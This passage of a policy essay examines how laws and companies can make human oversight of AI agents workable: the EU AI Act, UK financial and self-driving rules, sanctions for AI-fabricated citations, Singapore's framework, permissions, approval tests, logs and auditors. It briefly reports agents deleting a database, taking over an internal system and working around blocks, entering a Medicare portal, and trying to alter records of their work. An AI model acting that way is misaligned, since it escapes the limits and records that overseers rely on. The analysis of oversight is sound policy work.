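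A negligence trial can reveal more than a strict liability trial because the claimant has to examine what the defendant knew and did. The Benavides jury heard about the driver's 23 strikeouts because Tesla's precautions were in dispute. Under strict liability, much of that evidence would be irrelevant to whether the company had to pay. The company would have a financial reason to investigate privately, but no reason to share what it learned with the clinic or with other companies using the same agent.

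Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares liability with a no-fault compensation scheme. Such a scheme could pay victims quickly from a common fund without deciding who was responsible, even if the company that caused the harm had gone bankrupt. But if every company paid the same amount into the fund, the scheme would give a company no added reason to fix a dangerous agent. Contributions would have to reflect each company's safety record, and someone would have to investigate accidents to keep those records accurate.

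Even if the company pays the clinic, it could still discipline the manager for missing the vaccine route. To reduce its losses, the company might restrict what the agent can do or tell the manager to approve 600 actions a week instead of 60. At 5 minutes each, those approvals would take 50 hours, but the manager would still have only 8 hours for them.

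## Duties of supervision that people can carry out

A manager with 8 hours can't do 50 hours of approvals, even if the job description requires it. Legislators can make the same mistake as the freight company, because a law that requires a human to oversee an AI system doesn't by itself give that person the knowledge, time or authority to control it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has one of the most detailed rules on human oversight. The rule covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and divides oversight between the developer (called the "provider") and the deployer.

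The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the Act. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context, and the provider can either build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The supervisor must be able to:

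- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

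The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties of care, which a deployer can meet even if harm follows, but they regard the duty to suspend as absolute.

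These duties fall on organisations, not on the supervisor. If a deployer puts someone in charge of a high-risk system without the authority to stop it, the deployer breaks the law. This is better than only naming a responsible human. But the Act doesn't prevent an employer from disciplining a supervisor who misses something, and neither article specifies how much time a supervisor needs or how many decisions one person can oversee. "Support" could include time, but a deployer could also take it to mean only technical help.

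In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric, because the Act requires the provider to enable supervisors to be aware of it. But the deployer decides how many alerts supervisors receive and how long their shifts are. A supervisor who understands automation bias well may still approve too many requests when 300 are waiting.

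The freight company would probably have none of these duties. Planning delivery routes isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and under a 2026 amendment, a system meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient is not a safety component. If the agent also assigned drivers' shifts based on their past behaviour, it would probably count as high-risk because of its effect on the drivers, not the clinic.

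### The new timetable

The oversight duties don't apply to anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would check compliance. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties.

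Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts using a high-risk agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years. Developers change agents often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

The amendment also weakened a duty that covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because legislators thought the stricter duty was too heavy for smaller businesses.

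### How an oversight rule can make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and official guidance documents and finds three approaches. The mildest restricts decisions that rely "solely" on automation, another emphasises the official's discretion, and the strictest demands "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, as when a judge considers a score that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial.

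Green objects first that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and second that the policies then legitimise bad systems. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an error-prone tool to detect fraud. The public would object if the tool cut off benefits by itself, so the agency has a caseworker confirm each decision. The tool is no more accurate, but it is easier to adopt because the agency can tell critics that a human is in charge. When the tool wrongly accuses someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, who has become a moral crumple zone.

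Green would replace reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then have to be able to review and approve the justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. If a tool violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding human oversight would not make it acceptable.

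*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a similar error, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something people do well, such as handling unusual cases, and add a person to do it. But the combination may not have the strengths of both, because a person who watches a machine all day works differently from one who does the job directly.

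They also point out that policymakers may want a human involved for quite different reasons. Some people are there to correct errors, counter bias or take over in an emergency. Others give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person affected, slow the process down or help users deal with the system. A human may also be there to preserve a job, show that somebody took part or take the blame.

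These roles need different conditions. Someone whose role is to treat a benefits claimant with respect needs time to listen and some freedom to act on what they hear, but not a detailed knowledge of the software. Someone whose role is to slow the process down may need only the power to delay it. Correcting errors is much more demanding, because the person must recognise the error and have time to act on it. If a rule doesn't specify the role, a company can hire someone to take the blame and call the job error correction. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of just adding a human.

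### Replies to the critics

One reply to Green is that oversight can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A person about to lose their benefits may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to another person. This is a good reason to keep a caseworker, but it doesn't help the clinic, which cares only about whether somebody would have noticed the warm depot.

People's ability to oversee a system depends on how their employer and the system's designers arrange the work. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, rejected its plans far more often than its individual permission requests. The biology laboratory caught an agent's shortcut because it had set aside time to read the logs. These examples suggest that oversight fails under common conditions but need not always fail. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could go ahead if it had evidence that its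 supervisors can do the job.

The AI Act could also answer the complaint about legitimising bad systems. If nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system, it doesn't meet Article 14, and the provider shouldn't be able to sell it. On this reading, the Act would keep some systems off the market, but only if regulators tested whether supervisors could find errors in practice. Reed and colleagues warn that compliance with the Act tends to become box-ticking, and a regulator can confirm that a system has a stop button without checking whether supervisors would know when to press it.

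Green's alternative also has limits. Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a freight company, which doesn't answer to voters. Approval in advance also can't replace a person who responds when an agent does something unexpected. Green doesn't propose handing decisions over to algorithms, and advance approval can work alongside human supervision if the institution first checks that the supervisor's job is possible.

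*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures of human oversight are often outside the human's control. It recommends that the law distinguish between ways of involving people and assign legal responsibility according to what each way can achieve. Several existing rules are already meant to do this.

### Four ways to match duties to power

| Rule | Who answers | What they can control | What happens when they can't control the outcome |
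|---|---|---|---|
| UK rules for senior managers in finance | A named senior manager, as well as the firm | Staff, budgets, suppliers and whether to launch | The manager has met the duty if they took reasonable steps |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company, for how the car drives | The car's design, its updates and where it may drive itself | The person in the driving seat has immunity, and regulators can withdraw the car's authorisation |
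| Court sanctions for false citations | The lawyer who signs or files the document | What goes into the document | The lawyer can leave out anything they can't check |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | The organisation using the agent, with tasks for its staff and suppliers | Permissions, checkpoints, training and contracts | It should limit the agent, but the framework sets no penalty |

In British financial firms, a Statement of Responsibilities records what each senior manager is in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can take action against the manager personally, but they have to show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

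A case from before AI agents shows what a supervisor can do when the technology belongs to someone else. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A supplier had run the project with many subcontractors. Abarca could not have inspected all their work, but the regulator found that he had not done enough to get better evidence that they were ready, which he could have asked for.

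*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) considers whether this approach will still work when agents make the decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, commissioned the review. Mills uses five levels of autonomy, from the human operating the AI as a tool to the human only observing it. He concludes that the senior manager rules work well at the first three levels, where people still make the decisions. The rules become harder to apply when the human only approves what an agent has prepared. When the human only observes, meaningful human control is "likely to be difficult to evidence".

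Firms told Mills that they wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps, and none said that the rules should change. He recommends that the FCA clarify what counts. He also wants firms to be able to show that their controls work, for example by continuing to test an agent after launch and detecting when it goes outside its limits. For agents that act for a customer, he expects limited mandates that the customer can revoke to replace approval of each decision.

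These recommendations are not rules. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The UK government wants to halve the regulatory burden of the senior manager rules while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

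The approach is fair because senior managers usually have the powers that a supervisor lacks. At the freight company, it would apply to the executive who chose 8 hours of supervision and decided which actions needed no approval. As under the *Park* doctrine, liability depends partly on a person's position, but reasonable care is a complete defense. If the executive took every reasonable step and the vaccines still spoiled, no individual would be at fault.

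A senior manager can also lack information. Reed and colleagues note that FCA rules partly address this when firms outsource important work. The firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. Large technology suppliers responded by offering contracts designed for financial firms. The rules leave the firm's duty in place and give it more power to carry that duty out. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agents to resist such terms, because the main risk is unexpected behaviour, which is so hard to predict.

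The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes some duties from the person in a self-driving car. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who could take over the driving but isn't currently doing it. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person is not criminally liable for how the car drives, so they can't be convicted of speeding if the car speeds. They are still responsible for things they can control, such as having insurance and being fit to take over.

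An authorised company is responsible for how the car drives. It must ensure that the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, and regulators can fine it or suspend the car's authorisation. Withholding safety information from them can be a crime. The safety principles used in the test must be written with the aim of making cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that Reed and colleagues would extend to AI agents in general. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate people injured while a car is driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

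The immunity makes sense because a car legally counts as driving itself only if it can do so safely without a person monitoring it and ready to intervene immediately. If it needs such a person, they are still the driver in law. A company therefore can't advertise a car as autonomous while relying on constant human attention to make it safe. The driver in the Tempe crash would not have had immunity, because Uber's test car needed someone to watch the road.

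The hardest moment is when the car asks the human to take over. The user-in-charge has a set period to respond and loses the immunity when that period ends. If the period is too short, the user-in-charge faces the same problem the Air France pilots faced when their autopilot disconnected. Nobody yet knows how well the arrangement will work, because in 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

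No authority certifies office agents in this way, and it would be difficult to test a general-purpose agent on every job a customer might give it. But a company could apply the same idea by deciding in advance which actions an agent may take without a supervisor, testing the agent on them, and telling supervisors in writing that they won't be held responsible for those actions.

A strict duty to check can also be fair. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had used the chatbot for research, and Peter LoDuca had signed the document without reading the cases. They kept defending the citations after the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The judge said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers have to ensure their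 filings are accurate.

Courts have since been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case over false citations, though only one of them had obtained the citations from ChatGPT. In England, the High Court warned the same year that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

A lawyer who signs for work that a machine produced has much more control than the freight manager. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, so checking 30 citations at 5 minutes each would take two and a half hours. The document has no effect until the lawyer files it, and before then the lawyer can remove any case they can't find. LoDuca took the blame for a colleague's mistake, but he wasn't in a moral crumple zone, because he could easily have prevented it.

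The same duty would be unreasonable for a lawyer whose agent sorts 100,000 documents before a trial, since reading them all would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Courts would have to ask whether the lawyer tested the agent and checked a sensible sample of its sorting.

Sanctions haven't stopped people from submitting AI-invented material to courts. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred such cases. They show that people often skip a check even when it is easy and their reputation is at risk. The total doesn't show whether sanctions reduced the rate, because many more lawyers were using AI by then.

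In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It recommends dividing responsibilities within the organisation among senior decision-makers, the teams that build the product, security staff and users. Contracts should specify what model developers and other suppliers have to do.

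The framework also recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, requiring human approval before important steps such as irreversible actions, and checking over time whether human oversight still works. These recommendations fit agents better than a general duty to watch them. At the freight company, senior managers would decide whether the agent could handle medical cargo, the technical team would block unsuitable depots, and the manager would review the few decisions that needed judgement.

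The framework's weakness is enforcement. If senior managers give the freight manager an impossible job, it doesn't penalise them or give the manager a defence. A court could use the framework as evidence of reasonable care, but only if somebody sues.

### Limits and approvals

Narrow permissions are the most promising measure inside a company, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. Reed and colleagues argue that companies need technical limits on what an agent can do, as well as policies for reviewing its decisions. In the delivery example, the rule that blocks refrigerated loads from warm depots removes most of the remaining risk at low cost. The example's figures are invented, however, and there don't seem to be any published comparisons of accident rates between companies with narrow and broad permissions.

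The PocketOS incident indirectly supports narrow permissions, because a token that could only manage web domains would not have let the agent delete the database. But limits can fail when an agent looks for ways around them. After OpenAI's agents took over an internal system in July 2026, OpenAI blocked one weakness and the agents found another. Narrow permissions are therefore more dependable against ordinary mistakes than against an agent that is skilled at hacking and has a reason to get past them.

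Human approval works best when a company reserves it for actions that matter. Suppose the freight company requires the manager to approve every route change for refrigerated or medical cargo, rather than letting the agent choose which ones to flag. If there are 90 such changes a week and each takes 5 minutes to review, the manager spends 7.5 hours a week on reviews, including the review of the vaccine route. If there are 300, the reviews take 25 hours, and the company has to hire more supervisors, give the agent less of this work, or find a safe way to exempt some changes.

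Some evidence supports asking supervisors for approval less often. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands from the start and missed even more after many requests, so fewer requests may help without being enough. A company could also make some approvals unnecessary by making actions reversible. For example, if a cloud service keeps a deleted database for three days before erasing it, a supervisor has three days to notice the deletion.

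Companies can test whether their own approvals work. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff examine, partly to measure how many they catch. The freight company could add 40 dangerous but fake routes to the manager's queue over several months. Catching 36 would be good evidence that approval was useful. If the manager caught only 5, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, the company should stop counting approval as a safeguard. The test would also provide the evidence that Green wants organisations to have before they rely on human oversight. The company should use the results to judge the job as well as the manager, since most people might do equally badly with the same queue.

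### Records of authority

Most approval logs record the last person to click. A log protects a supervisor better if it also records who gave the agent its instruction and permissions, which version of the model was running, and who decided that an action needed no approval. Mills, quoted by Reed and colleagues, writes that regulators and consumers need to know "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result".

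An ordinary approval log would have no entry for the vaccine shipment's route, because nobody had to approve it. A log of authority would record which executive had exempted route changes from approval, and when. The clinic would then know whom to ask, and the company would find it harder to blame the loss on the manager.

Logs help explain harm more than they help prevent it. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, even though it had records of the activity. Logs are also useful only if the agent can't change them, and during the Hugging Face breach, agents looked for ways to alter the records of their work.

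Reed and colleagues add that better records can make a company worse off. A company that monitors its agent closely gathers evidence of its own failures, which it may then have to act on and which can cause trouble with several regulators at once. A company that monitors very little can plausibly say it didn't know. Regulators could respond by punishing companies that don't monitor their agents and being more lenient with those that find and report problems. The UK's data protection regulator already considers self-reporting when it decides how to respond to a breach.

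### Owning the workflow

Two of the conditions behind Romanchuk and Bondar's "responsibility vacuum" are that an organisation assigns authority one decision at a time and that nobody is accountable for batches of decisions. A company can change both by putting one person in charge of the whole workflow. At the freight company, a director of operations might be responsible for route planning, including the agent's work. The director would need to know how often the agent makes serious mistakes, what limits it has and whether the supervisors can keep up, but would not claim to understand each of the 3,000 actions.

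The owner needs the power to keep the agent's important actions within the number the manager can review. An owner without that power would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. If the manager has 8 hours a week and each important approval takes 5 minutes, the manager can review 96 a week. The owner should be able to pay for more hours or stop the agent from starting a 97th such action until the following week.

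Nobody seems to have measured whether workflow ownership reduces harm from agents. The closest evidence is the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the senior manager rules, in which about 95% of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms have reasons to give their regulator a favourable answer, and the survey didn't measure harm to customers.

Passi and Singh also recommend dividing oversight between builders and deployers. Builders should make it easier to trace an agent's output to the steps that produced it, and give users practical ways to constrain the agent beforehand. Deployers should make sure that supervisors can act on what they find. Passi and Singh based these recommendations on observing people at work and did not test them in a trial.

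Supervisors' time and authority may matter more than any particular tool. The freight manager should be able to pause the agent without first proving that something is wrong, because the harm may be done before the manager can prove it. If the company does nothing after the workload doubles and the manager reports in writing that 8 hours are no longer enough, its records will show that it knew about the problem.

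### Outside auditors

A company that designs its own oversight may be a poor judge of it. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers require independent review and access to the records of any incident. A recent American commitment applies to developers instead. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline the White House announced on 3 December.

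Outside auditors could examine decisions made far above the supervisors, who usually can't do so themselves. An auditor at OpenAI in early July 2026 might have asked who had the authority to stop the cybersecurity tests and what that person knew about the earlier incidents.

Audits would need to cover deployers as well as developers, because deployers make many of the decisions that determine whether supervision can work. Auditors who examined only the delivery agent's developer might discover that the agent ignores unwritten constraints, but they wouldn't learn that the freight company had given one manager 8 hours to supervise 3,000 actions.
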